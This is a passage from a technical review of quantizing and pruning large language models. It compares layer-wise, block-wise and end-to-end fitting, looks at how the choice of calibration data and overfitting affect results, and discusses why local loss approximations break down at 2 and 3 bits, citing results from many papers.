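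In *First-Order Error Matters*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues ran GPTQ and GPTAQ as baselines for another method. On 3-bit Llama-3-8B, GPTAQ had better perplexity than GPTQ (8.92 versus 9.86) but lower accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions (53.8% versus 55.4%). On 3-bit Llama-2-7B, the two had nearly the same perplexity, but GPTAQ's MMLU accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 40.3% for GPTQ.

### AA-SVD and the effect of refining a whole block

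In *AA-SVD*, Sinha and Fleuret (2026) compare the three input choices for low-rank factorisation. They first factorise each matrix in a block separately. They then refine the block by training all of its factorised matrices together until its output on drifted inputs is close to the original block's output on original inputs.

The table gives WikiText2 perplexity for LLaMA-7B before and after refinement. The original model's perplexity is 5.68.

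| Loss for the first stage | 80% of parameters kept | 60% of parameters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error only | 20,000 → 7.35 | 500,000 → 10.93 |
| Original inputs | 7.89 → 6.89 | 13.11 → 8.35 |
| Drifted inputs | 8.22 → 7.28 | 14.87 → 8.54 |
| Drifted inputs with original targets | 7.68 → 7.08 | 12.19 → 8.52 |

Original targets work best without refinement, but original inputs work best after it, so Sinha and Fleuret use original inputs in the final method. Original targets probably lose their advantage because refinement already uses them, so the first stage no longer has to correct inherited error.

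Refinement matters much more than the choice of inputs. When 80% of the parameters remain, the model compressed with the weight-error loss is useless before refinement, but afterwards it nearly matches the refined drifted-input model. So if a whole block can be trained, the loss used for individual matrices mostly determines where that training starts.

### Fitting single matrices, blocks and larger spans

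Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, provide the broadest comparison of how much of the model to train at once. They pruned models of up to 72 billion parameters, kept the positions of the zeros fixed, and trained the remaining weights to reproduce the original model's activations. The part they trained at one time ranged from a single matrix to a quarter of the model. Most of their tests use 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights.

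Fitting one matrix at a time gave clearly worse models, but not because the individual fits were poor. On LLaMA-3-8B, the matrix-local error was similar however much of the model was fitted at once, while the accumulated error was much larger when matrices were fitted one at a time. The matrix-local error was therefore almost the same for good and bad models.

Perplexity was 19.2 when each matrix was fitted alone and 10.7 with half blocks, where the attention part and the MLP part are each fitted as a unit. Wagner and colleagues tested whether this division matters by also splitting each block into three artificial groups, each containing a nonlinearity, that mixed attention and MLP matrices. Perplexity was 12.1, so most of the benefit comes from training several matrices together across a nonlinearity, not from keeping the attention and MLP parts separate.

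There are two plausible reasons for this. When several matrices are trained together, a later one can compensate for errors in an earlier one. The loss also excludes errors that the nonlinearity removes. Suppose an activation function sets negative numbers to zero, and compression changes its input from −3 to −2. A loss on the matrix output includes an error of 1, but a loss measured after the activation function includes no error, because both values become zero.

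More calibration data helps little when each matrix is fitted separately. Increasing the number of samples from 128 to 8,192 left LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity at about 18.8 with matrix-by-matrix fitting, but lowered it from 13.07 to 10.78 when half a block was fitted at a time.

Beyond half a block, larger spans brought little or nothing. These are the WikiText2 perplexities at 2:4 sparsity:

| Model | Pruned only | Half block | One block | Two blocks | Quarter of the model |
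|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.85 | 10.24 | 10.31 | 10.32 | 10.53 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 8.39 | 6.22 | 6.29 | 6.35 | 6.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 8.00 | 6.06 | 5.97 | 6.01 | 6.13 |

The small differences between spans probably mean little. The half-block result for LLaMA-3-8B varies from 9.96 to 11.24 between experiments, even in Wagner and colleagues' default set-up (drifted inputs, original targets and 1,024 samples of C4 text). The difference in memory is much clearer, with Qwen-2.5-32B needing 247 gigabytes less graphics memory when fitting half a block instead of 16.

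Fitting single matrices instead of whole blocks does less harm in larger models. On Qwen-2.5-72B pruned with Wanda, perplexity was 5.96 with single matrices and 5.86 with whole blocks, and task accuracy was practically equal. But Wanda had done little damage to this model (its perplexity was 5.99 before any fitting), so there was not much to repair. After magnitude pruning, which raised perplexity to 226, fitting single matrices brought it down to 6.88 and fitting blocks brought it down to 5.93. On LLaMA-2-70B pruned with Wanda, perplexity was 5.01 with single matrices and 4.56 with blocks. Matrix-by-matrix fitting is therefore safe for some very large models, but size alone does not guarantee it.

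### Local fitting against end-to-end training

If training larger spans always helped, training the whole model should work best. Wagner and colleagues compared block-wise fitting with MaskLoRA, which trains low-rank additions to the weights end to end while keeping the pruned weights at zero.

| Model and sparsity | Method | Samples | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
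| LLaMA-3-8B, 50% | Block-wise | 2,048 | 7.68 | 58.22% | 1.4 hours |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 50% | MaskLoRA | 131,072 | 7.70 | 58.13% | 19 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 2:4 | Block-wise | 2,048 | 8.93 | 64.16% | 1.5 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 2:4 | MaskLoRA | 131,072 | 8.89 | 64.02% | 196 hours |

Block-wise fitting gives practically the same results with 64 times fewer samples. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, where training every weight was feasible, full end-to-end training on 131,000 samples gave a perplexity of 15.85, while half-block fitting on 1,024 samples gave 15.60.

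This comparison changes both the training target and how much of the model is trained at once. Block-wise fitting copies the original model's activations, which provide thousands of target numbers for every token. The end-to-end runs learned from the actual next token, which is a much weaker signal. Some of the saving in data may therefore come from copying the original model rather than from training one block at a time. An end-to-end run that minimised KL divergence from the original model would be a fairer test. The comparison also covers only moderate pruning, and very low precision may favour end-to-end training.

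### Joining blocks and looking ahead

Shabanovi and colleagues tested larger spans for 4-bit quantization, both by training up to four neighbouring blocks together and by training a single block but measuring the error at the output of a later one. Measuring the error later in the model partly restores the output curvature that the layer-wise objective leaves out, because each error is then weighted by its effect on the next few blocks.

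On Llama-2-7B, both methods raised average accuracy over 11 tasks, but the benefit levelled off at two blocks. Neither method improved accuracy on Mistral-7B or OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B probably did not improve because fitting single blocks had already recovered the original model's accuracy, but this does not explain the Mistral-7B result. Overfitting does not seem to be the cause either, since using more calibration data or fewer training steps on Llama-2-7B did not improve accuracy. However, *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* did find overfitting when pruning.

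More training steps slowly improved accuracy, which makes some other reports of gains from joining blocks hard to interpret. An earlier method, CBQ, uses overlapping groups of blocks, so it trains many blocks more than once. Shabanovi and colleagues point out that its gains could come from this extra training rather than from the interaction between blocks.

### Why papers disagree about the choice of inputs

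Wagner and colleagues conclude that the choice of inputs makes no systematic difference, which seems to contradict the gains from QEP. Their detailed results suggest that the answer depends on the span. These are perplexities at 2:4 sparsity for all three choices:

| Model | Span | Original inputs | Drifted inputs | Drifted inputs with original targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Half block | 11.36 | 15.79 | 9.96 |
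| LLaMA-3-8B | One block | 10.95 | 11.14 | 10.34 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Two blocks | 10.56 | 10.74 | 10.34 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Eight blocks | 10.52 | 10.44 | 10.57 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Half block | 6.71 | 6.76 | 6.24 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | One block | 6.67 | 6.68 | 6.32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Two blocks | 6.60 | 6.56 | 6.35 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Ten blocks | 6.39 | 6.37 | 6.33 |

On both models, original targets help most with half blocks, and the advantage nearly disappears with the largest spans. This makes sense because training a large span already corrects the errors that each of its layers passes to the next. The two OPT models show this pattern less clearly, and at 50% sparsity the differences are small for every model. "No systematic difference" is a fair summary of all the results together, but it leaves out a sizeable effect for small spans in heavily pruned Llama models.

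The choice matters even more for single matrices, but in the opposite direction. On OPT-6.7B at 2:4 sparsity, matrix-by-matrix fitting gave a perplexity of 14.25 with drifted inputs and 293 with original targets. For this reason, Wagner and colleagues' main tests across model sizes compared single matrices fitted to drifted targets with blocks fitted to original ones. Some of the gap between matrices and blocks in those tests may therefore come from the targets. When both use drifted inputs, the gap on OPT-6.7B is modest, with a perplexity of 14.25 for single matrices and 13.29 for blocks.

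QEP fits single matrices to original targets and usually improves them. The most obvious difference from Wagner and colleagues' method is that QEP applies its correction at half strength instead of full strength, which would fit the findings of Cha and colleagues and of Lin and Wan. But QEP was also tested on quantization instead of pruning, and nobody seems to have varied the correction strength in Wagner and colleagues' setting.

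Differences between baselines also make the results harder to compare. For Llama-3-8B at 3 bits with one scale per row, Arai and Ichikawa report that QEP lowers GPTQ's perplexity from 64.5 to 18.8. Cha and colleagues report 24.8 for GPTQ in a similar setting, and against that baseline 18.8 would be a much smaller improvement. They also tested LDLQ, which they describe as an equivalent but faster way to do GPTQ's rounding. With one scale per 128 weights, however, LDLQ's perplexity was 14.99 and GPTQ's was 9.87, a larger gap than most of the gains attributed to better inputs.

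## Training too closely to the calibration data

Fitting several matrices or blocks together lets a compressed model correct more of its errors, but it also makes overfitting easier. The method can lower the error on the calibration text by fitting chance patterns in that sample, which raises the error on other text.

### Free weights and calibration tokens

One LLaMA-7B block has about 202 million weights, and pruning half of them leaves 101 million to adjust. A sample of 256 texts with 1,024 tokens each contains 262,144 tokens, or one for every 386 remaining weights. The shortage of data is somewhat less severe than this ratio suggests, because each token supplies 4,096 target numbers, which makes about 11 targets per remaining weight. But tokens from the same text share a topic and a style, so many of the targets are nearly redundant. As a result, many settings of the weights fit the sample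 about equally well but behave differently on other text.

Suppose an input feature is active in only one of the 256 texts, and in that text pruning happens to leave an output 0.3 too low. Training can raise the weight on that feature until the error disappears, which lowers the local loss. In other texts where the feature is active, the output was not 0.3 too low, so the change adds an error of 0.3.

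### The trade-off in LLaMA-7B

*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, by Sungbin Shin and colleagues, was the first study to set out this trade-off for pruning. Shin and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and OPT-125M, kept the zeros fixed, and compared four ways of fitting the rest:

- The layer-wise baseline handles each matrix separately.
- Block-wise fitting trains all remaining weights in a block to reproduce the block's original output.
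- Clean-input fitting does the same, but feeds the block the original model's activations. (The paper calls this global propagation. Wagner and colleagues read it as drifted inputs with original targets.)
- Cross-block fitting also trains two neighbouring blocks together, then moves along by one block, so that consecutive pairs overlap.

The table shows results for LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda. Each row adds one technique to the row above. The error is the accumulated error after the last block, measured on the C4 calibration text. Mean perplexity is the average over WikiText2, C4 and Penn Treebank (newspaper text).

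| Fitting | Calibration error | C4 perplexity | Mean perplexity | Mean accuracy, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.34 | 7.71 | 60.00% |
| Layer-wise | 3.56 | 9.28 | 9.77 | 54.24% |
| Block-wise | 1.33 | 8.70 | 9.02 | 55.14% |
| + clean inputs | 0.51 | 8.56 | 8.83 | 56.22% |
| + cross-block | 0.38 | 8.72 | 9.18 | 55.94% |

The first two techniques improved every measure. Cross-block fitting then cut the calibration error by another quarter, but the error on WikiText2 rose from 2.23 to 2.48 and perplexity rose on all three datasets. About three quarters of the increase in mean perplexity came from Penn Treebank. Accuracy fell by only 0.28 points, which is too small to mean much by itself.

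OPT-125M did not overfit in this way. With Wanda, cross-block fitting lowered its error on WikiText2 from 0.0080 to 0.0076 and its mean perplexity from 35.44 to 34.91. Accuracy fell from 37.89% to 37.24%, but the original model scores only 37.75%, so accuracy is of little use for distinguishing good and bad versions of this model.

Shin and colleagues suspect that larger models overfit more easily on the same amount of data. The weight counts fit this explanation, since half of an OPT-125M block is about 3.5 million weights, or 14 per calibration token instead of 386. Cross-block fitting also doubles the free weights without adding targets, because only the second block's output enters the loss. But as with CBQ, the extra training from overlapping blocks could be responsible.

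### Telling overfitting from distribution shift

The calibration text came from C4, so a higher error on WikiText2 could have another cause. Under distribution shift, the fit is right for text like the calibration sample but wrong for text of a different kind. A third possibility is that the local loss itself favours the wrong weights, as in the earlier example of two outputs with different curvatures. Measuring the error on new text helps to separate these causes:

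| Cause | Error on new text from the same corpus | Error on text from another corpus | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Usually rises | More data, or less fitting |
| Distribution shift | Falls | Rises | Different calibration text |
| Mismatched objective | Falls, but perplexity rises | May fall, but perplexity rises | A different loss |

In the Wanda experiment, cross-block fitting raised the error on held-out C4 text by 17%, from 1.98 to 2.31. The error rose by 11% on WikiText2 and 25% on Penn Treebank. The calibration text also came from C4, so distribution shift alone cannot explain the increase there, and overfitting is the best explanation for most of the damage. Distribution shift may account for some of the larger increase on Penn Treebank.

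A large gap between calibration and held-out error does not by itself mean that fitting has gone too far. The best model in the table, from before cross-block fitting, already had a held-out C4 error about four times its calibration error.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, looked for a mismatch between a layer's local loss and the whole model's performance. They quantized Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to 3 bits with AWQ, then searched one layer at a time for different roundings that further lowered that layer's local loss. In 18 of 32 cases, the lower local loss came with higher perplexity on the same calibration text. In a separate test on held-out text from WikiText2, 73.8% of 560 such changes to the AWQ model raised perplexity, as did 47.1% of 560 changes to a GPTQ model.

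They also prove that more calibration data need not help. Suppose one rounding has the lowest expected local loss, but another gives a better model. As the number of samples grows, the measured local losses approach their expected values, so exact minimisation eventually chooses the first rounding every time. More data removes the sampling error but not the mismatch between local loss and model performance.

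The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. By default, Zhao and colleagues score candidate roundings on only 512 activation vectors per layer, but each layer of this model has at least 2,048 inputs. A search on so few vectors can overfit, even if the perplexity test uses the full calibration text. The same concern applies to their test on 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, where minimising the local loss alone raised perplexity by orders of magnitude even with larger calibration sets.

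### SparseGPT gained no accuracy

With SparseGPT, the full set of fitting techniques lowered LLaMA-7B's calibration error from 2.86 to 0.37 and its mean perplexity from 9.67 to 8.99, but mean accuracy fell from 55.49% to 55.07%. Shin and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT has already adjusted the remaining weights to the calibration text, so further fitting does little for tasks that differ from that text.

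Overfitting alone is a poor explanation, because perplexity was better than the baseline on all three datasets. The drop in average accuracy also comes mostly from one task, RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, where accuracy fell from 58.12% to 55.60%. Average accuracy on the other six tasks was 55.05% before and 54.99% after. Accuracy therefore stayed flat, although it remains puzzling that such a large reduction in error brought no gain.

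### More calibration data

If a small sample causes the damage, a larger one should reduce it. Wagner and colleagues varied the number of C4 samples for LLaMA-3-8B at 2:4 sparsity, where perplexity is about 22 before any fitting:

| Samples | One matrix | Half block | One block | Eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.85 | 15.43 | 14.78 | 15.11 |
| 64 | 19.37 | 13.69 | 13.33 | 13.36 |
| 1,024 | 18.80 | 11.24 | 11.29 | 11.26 |
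| 8,192 | 18.76 | 10.78 | 10.82 | 10.84 |

More data helps the fitting of wider spans about as much as the fitting of half blocks, and the results do not reproduce the harm from cross-block fitting. These samples are four times as long as those in the LLaMA-7B experiment, so 64 of them contain the same number of tokens, 262,144. With that much data, fitting eight blocks together works as well as fitting one at a time. Even with 16 samples, fitting was much better than no fitting.

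Several quantization methods from 2026 depend much less on sample size. *LoopQuant* (2026), which quantizes models that reuse the same layers repeatedly, reports only marginal gains between 32 and 512 samples, and a perplexity difference of about 0.02 between 256 and 512. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) also finds nearly constant perplexity over the same range, with the best result at around 256 samples. For pruning, *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) describes a correction that relies mainly on statistics of the weights. The method stayed stable on LLaMA-2-13B with very little calibration data, as expected, since it does little fitting.

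*FluxBin* (2026) reports a different pattern for 2-bit LLaMA-2-7B, whose quality improved with more C4 samples at first and then declined beyond 512. The paper calls this calibration overfitting, but a larger random sample from the same corpus should reduce overfitting. Distribution shift explains the decline better, because a more precise estimate of C4's statistics can make the compressed model worse on other text. Chance variation could also produce a small decline.

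### Calibration text written by the model

A language model can write its own calibration text, which may resemble its training data more closely than a public corpus does. Shin and colleagues generated 10,240 English texts with the original LLaMA-7B and added some of them to the calibration set. As they added more, both the error on WikiText2 and perplexity generally fell. This supports using self-generated text, but the improvement could also have come from the larger sample rather than the source of the text. Adding the same amount of C4 text would have separated the two effects.

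Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, fixed the amount of calibration data at 128 texts of 2,048 tokens. They had each model generate its own texts from only a start-of-text token. For multilingual models, they also restricted the first word to encourage English. The table shows average task accuracy after SparseGPT pruning to 2:4 sparsity, over five calibration sets.

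| Model | Original | C4 | WikiText | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 49.7% | 48.3% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 65.8% | 54.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 57.3% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

Calibrating on a model's own text helped Gemma and Phi-2 but was slightly worse than using C4 for Mistral and Llama 3.1. For Phi-2, 16 of its own texts worked about as well as 128 from C4. The source of the text mattered much less for 4-bit quantization than for pruning. When calibrated on random tokens instead of the best text, Gemma scored only half a point lower with AWQ but more than seven points lower with SparseGPT.

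### Covering the tasks the model will do

The disadvantage on Llama 3.1 looks different when the evaluation includes code and mathematics. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, again using 128 texts of 2,048 tokens. They measured retention, the compressed model's score as a share of the original's:

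| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Model's own text, method of Williams and colleagues | 57.2% | 84.0% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

The model's own text was again slightly worse than C4 on general and commonsense tasks, consistent with Williams and colleagues, but its average was higher because it did better on code and mathematics. Every row uses the same number of tokens, so these differences mostly reflect distribution shift. Text generated separately for each of the four areas averaged 57.1%, which was higher still. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 75.8%, compared with 74.0% for the mix of real text.

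The choice of calibration text matters more under heavier pruning. The equal mix beat C4 by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and by 18.8 at 60%. The choice also matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda, where the best and worst of the main calibration sets were only 4.4 points apart. Xu and colleagues think a likely reason is that SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, though they say the difference does not prove it.

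Block-wise fitting is also sensitive to the source of the calibration data. When Wagner and colleagues fitted Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct at 2:4 sparsity on code instead of C4, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 25.9% to 54.9%. But its WikiText2 perplexity rose from 6.40 to 8.08, and its accuracy on general tasks fell from 69.1% to 65.9%.

Results below 4 bits also depend on the source of the calibration data. Question-answering scores varied by 3.9 to 7.4 points across the calibration recipes in *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), depending on the model, while scores on text-generation tasks varied by 13.5 to 26.7 points.

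Some recent methods therefore draw their calibration text from the intended use. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) uses the reasoning the original model writes in response to task prompts. *SAGE* (2026) fits 2-bit blocks on the original model's answers to prompts about code, mathematics, tool use and general conversation.

### Penalising large weight errors

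Regularisation adds a penalty that discourages the fit from moving too far in directions that the calibration data barely tests. QEP's half-strength correction works partly in this way. Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct version, Distributionally Robust Quantization (DRQ), which minimises

local loss + α × max ‖(V − W)u‖², over directions u with uᵀCu = 1.

The second term is the largest output error that an input of limited size can cause. The matrix C, a mix of the calibration inputs' statistics and the identity matrix, sets the size limit in each direction. The weight α sets the penalty's strength.

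Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with mean squares of 1 and 0.001 on the calibration text. Candidate A has weight errors of 0.1 and 0 for these inputs, and candidate B has errors of 0 and 1. Their local losses are 0.01 and 0.001, so B looks better. But if the second input's mean square rises to 1 on new text, B's loss rises to 1 while A's stays at 0.01. With C equal to the identity and α = 0.1, the penalised losses on the calibration text are 0.011 for A and 0.101 for B, so the method picks A.

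DRQ starts from a quantized model and changes how some of its weights are rounded. On 3-bit Llama 3.1 8B, quantized by GPTQ with WikiText2 as calibration data, it left WikiText2 perplexity almost unchanged (8.60 before, 8.61 after) but lowered C4 perplexity from 15.39 to 14.91. Average task accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.5%. The perplexity gain on C4, which was not used for calibration, is consistent with protection against distribution shift.

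The penalty needs tuning. With GPTQ, 17 of 20 settings improved both perplexities and accuracy on 3-bit Llama 3.2 3B, but with AWQ only 11 did. For the main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues chose the settings using 64 texts from another corpus, so some of the benefit may come from this extra data.

### Fewer or gentler training steps

Stopping earlier limits how far the weights can adapt to the sample. *OPTIMA* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning pruned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 128 C4 texts. Between 1 and 128 steps, the results went from negligible gains to severe degradation. With the best number of steps, average accuracy was still 0.20 to 1.41 points lower than with OPTIMA's own method, which finds the surviving weights of each matrix by quadratic programming. Early stopping prevented the damage here but recovered little accuracy. Local fitting may tolerate more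 steps because it has thousands of targets per token.

Learning rates may also help explain the conflicting results on wider spans. Shin and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for ten passes over the data, with no weight decay. Wagner and colleagues found that wider spans do no consistent harm above 8 billion parameters. They tried rates of at most 0.0001 and chose among one, five and ten passes. The lower rates, and sometimes fewer passes, could have prevented the overfitting, but Wagner and colleagues also used different models and more data.

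## Compressing so strongly that the local approximation fails

The Taylor expansion behind the layer-wise objective holds only for small errors. If compression changes the weights too much, the expansion no longer describes the model's loss, and more calibration data can't fix this.

### A bowl with an edge

Without its gradient term, the second-order approximation ½ ΔwᵀHΔw describes a bowl with the original weights at the bottom. The real loss follows this shape only near those weights. Further out, it may level off, or suddenly become steep in a direction that looked flat.

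Low-bit quantization moves the weights far from their original values. For normally distributed weights, the best grids at 4, 3 and 2 bits move the weight vector by about 10%, 19% and 34% of its own length (the square roots of the squared errors given earlier). In some papers, the format called 2-bit has only three levels (−1, 0 and 1 times a step size), and the best such grid moves the weights by about 44%.

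Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, construct a two-weight example in which the local approximation leads to the wrong grid point. Along one direction the loss has ordinary curvature. Across it, the loss is flat up to a certain distance and then rises steeply. The grid is at an angle to both directions, so each grid point combines errors in both.

Suppose the curvature along the first direction is 1, the flat region extends 0.5 to either side, and the wall beyond it has a curvature of 10. With the original weights at (0.74, −0.15) and each weight restricted to −1, 0 or 1, the two relevant candidates are:

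| Grid point | Error along | Error across | Predicted loss increase | True loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (0, 1) | −0.07 | 1.37 | 0.002 | 3.752 |

The second-order approximation selects (0, 1), while plain rounding gives the far better (1, 0). A better estimate of the Hessian would not help, because the approximation already uses the exact Hessian. Loss-weighted methods such as YAQA can therefore fail in the same way if the weights move far enough. *REAL-Q* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on a fixed curvature matrix by taking gradient steps while quantizing a layer.

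### GPTQ and fine-tuning on the same data

In *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs*, Xu and colleagues compared GPTQ with end-to-end training on 11 models: five from the GPT-2 family, five from the OPT family, and Llama 2 7B. They quantized the weights to 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits, with three levels at 2 bits. Both methods used the same 128 passages from WikiText2's training text.

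The end-to-end method was quantization-aware fine-tuning. It keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, rounds them for each forward pass, and computes the next-token loss with the rounded values. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which treats rounding in the backward pass as if it left the weights unchanged. The gradient updates the full-precision copy, but the finished model contains only the rounded weights.

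Fine-tuning ran for eight passes over the data, or 1,024 steps. Xu and colleagues chose its learning rate based on the whole model's loss on validation text. For GPTQ, they tuned the damping, a constant added to the Hessian's diagonal for numerical stability, to minimize the error in each layer.

In their detailed results for the largest model of each family, GPTQ always had a lower layer-wise error than plain rounding, while fine-tuning left this error about the same or increased it. Yet the fine-tuned models predicted test text better than the GPTQ models, and in some cases GPTQ predicted it worse than plain rounding. Across all 11 models, fine-tuning's advantage was largest at 4 bits and below. In a check on the number of fine-tuning steps, a single pass over the 128 passages was enough to beat GPTQ.

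Even after fine-tuning, the best GPT-2 models for a given memory size had 6 or 8 bits per weight, and the best OPT and Llama models had 4, 6 or 8. A smaller model at one of these precisions was better than a larger one compressed to 2 or 3 bits.

### The basin around OPT-125M

To explain the split, Xu and colleagues moved the weights of OPT-125M away from their original values in many random directions and measured the loss at increasing distances. The curves were similar in every direction. The loss rose quadratically at first, then left the quadratic curve and levelled off at a high value. The distance at which this happens is the radius of the basin.

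They then located the quantized models on this map:

| Bits | Plain rounding | Loss with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | Inside the basin | Low |
| 4 | Near the edge | High |
| 3 and 2 | Outside the basin | High |

GPTQ's solutions were further from the original weights than plain rounding's, but they lay in directions where the loss initially rises more slowly. At 8 and 6 bits, the solutions were still inside the loss basin around the original weights, so this slower rise gave GPTQ a lower loss than plain rounding. At lower precision, the solutions were so much further away that the slope near the original weights was a poor guide to their loss, and GPTQ did about as badly as plain rounding.

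The fine-tuned solutions were also slightly further from the original weights than those from plain rounding, yet their loss was much lower. Along a straight line from the original weights to a quantized solution outside the basin, the loss rose and then fell. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had found a separate basin. Measuring the slope and curvature at the original weights could not have revealed this basin.

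They conclude that local and end-to-end optimisation become misaligned when ‖Δw‖, the distance that plain rounding moves the weights, is much larger than R, the basin's radius.

If rounding errors are spread evenly over a step of size s, this distance is about s√(D/12) for D weights. OPT-125M has about 85 million weights in its blocks, so the distance is about 2,700 times the step size. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and therefore the distance.

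This condition is a warning sign but not a complete test. The wrong candidate can have the lower local loss even where the quadratic approximation is exact, as in the earlier example of two outputs with different curvatures. Weights outside the radius can also still work well, as in the fine-tuned models.

### How far the result carries

Xu and colleagues used one scale for each whole weight matrix. Common practice is to use one scale per row or per group of 64 or 128 weights, which allows smaller steps where the weights are small. Their models therefore probably left the basin at a higher bit-width than they would have with finer scales. Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize OPT-175B to 3 bits and came close to the original model's perplexity, so GPTQ can work well at a precision where it failed in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

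Finer scales do not seem to be enough at 2 bits. *Beyond 4 bits* tests two rotation-based methods with one scale per 128 weights and no further training. At 4 bits, the better method was within 2.3 points of the original model's accuracy on seven question-answering tasks for every model tested. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to about 29% with both methods, roughly chance.

The landscape comes from a very small model. Li, Ma and Cui suggest that larger models may have wider basins, which would let them tolerate coarser rounding. If so, the bit-widths in the table above do not apply to a model with billions of parameters, although the condition might still apply.

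The comparison of methods also favours fine-tuning somewhat. Fine-tuning on WikiText2 trains a model to predict that kind of text, while GPTQ only approximates the original model. This could explain small differences at 6 or 8 bits, but probably not the large ones at 2 and 3. Xu and colleagues found the same misalignment when they repeated part of the experiment on C4 and LAMBADA. They chose the settings for fine-tuning by the whole model's loss and those for GPTQ by the layer error. That is a fair test of the local loss as a proxy, but a different damping might have given better GPTQ models.

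### Why gradients at the rounded weights help

In the two-weight example, the gradient at the original weights is zero. At the bad grid point (0, 1), it has a component of about 8.7 across the flat region, so a descent step moves the weights back towards that region. Quantization-aware fine-tuning can use this gradient because it computes gradients at the rounded weights. Li, Ma and Cui prove that the rounded weights return to the low-loss region in a finite number of steps if the region is wide enough compared with the rounding error and the training steps are small enough.

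They also tested whether extra training alone could explain the benefit. DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, has an accuracy of 72.1% before compression. At 3 bits, its accuracy was 56.8% with GPTQ and 66.6% with quantization-aware fine-tuning on the same grid. When they trained it at full precision with the same budget and then applied GPTQ, accuracy was 56.7%. The improvement therefore came from including the rounding in training.

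Fine-tuning may not bring the model back towards its original behaviour. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, trained a three-level version of Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The rounded model's loss fell while the full-precision copy's loss rose substantially, so the trained weights worked only after rounding. *ParetoQ* (2025) likewise reports that how models learn changes sharply between 3 bits and 2.

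### Local and end-to-end training at 2 bits

Local training can still help a lot at this precision. *EfficientQAT* (2024) first trains one block at a time to match the original block's output, and then trains the step sizes end to end. The table shows its results for Llama-2-7B at 2 bits, with one scale per 64 weights. Perplexity is the average over WikiText2 and C4, and accuracy is the average over five tasks.

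| Training | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.22 | 64.9% |
| 2 bits, no training | 453.49 | 40.7% |
| Block by block | 8.53 | 59.0% |
| End to end, step sizes only | 9.33 | 55.7% |
| Both stages | 7.68 | 60.1% |

Block-wise training beat end-to-end training here, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' result. But the block-wise stage trained all the weights, while the end-to-end stage trained only step sizes, a tiny share of the parameters. Unlike GPTQ, the block-wise stage used 4,096 texts, trained the matrices of a block together, and computed gradients at the rounded weights. It still left errors, and adding a short end-to-end stage removed over a third of the remaining gap in perplexity.

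Two studies from October 2026 measured the effect of adding end-to-end training to a locally fitted 2-bit model. *Beyond 4 bits* reran EfficientQAT with web text in both stages. *E8-QAT* (Lei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rounded each group of eight weights to a point on a fixed lattice, using a layer-wise method related to GPTQ, and then trained the weights end to end.

| Study and model | Measure | Original | Local fitting | After end-to-end training |
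|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond 4 bits*, Phi-4-mini | Question answering | 71.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| *Beyond 4 bits*, Llama 3.1 8B | Question answering | 73.1% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| *Beyond 4 bits*, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Question answering | 72.6% | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText perplexity | 9.01 | 20.79 | 13.77 |
| Lei and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.4% | 55.7% | 80.1% |

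End-to-end training helped in every row, but it also added training on 3.3 million tokens in *Beyond 4 bits* and six passes over about 51 million tokens for Lei and colleagues' Qwen model. The table therefore shows that local fitting left repairable damage, but not whether the same amount of extra local training would also have repaired it.

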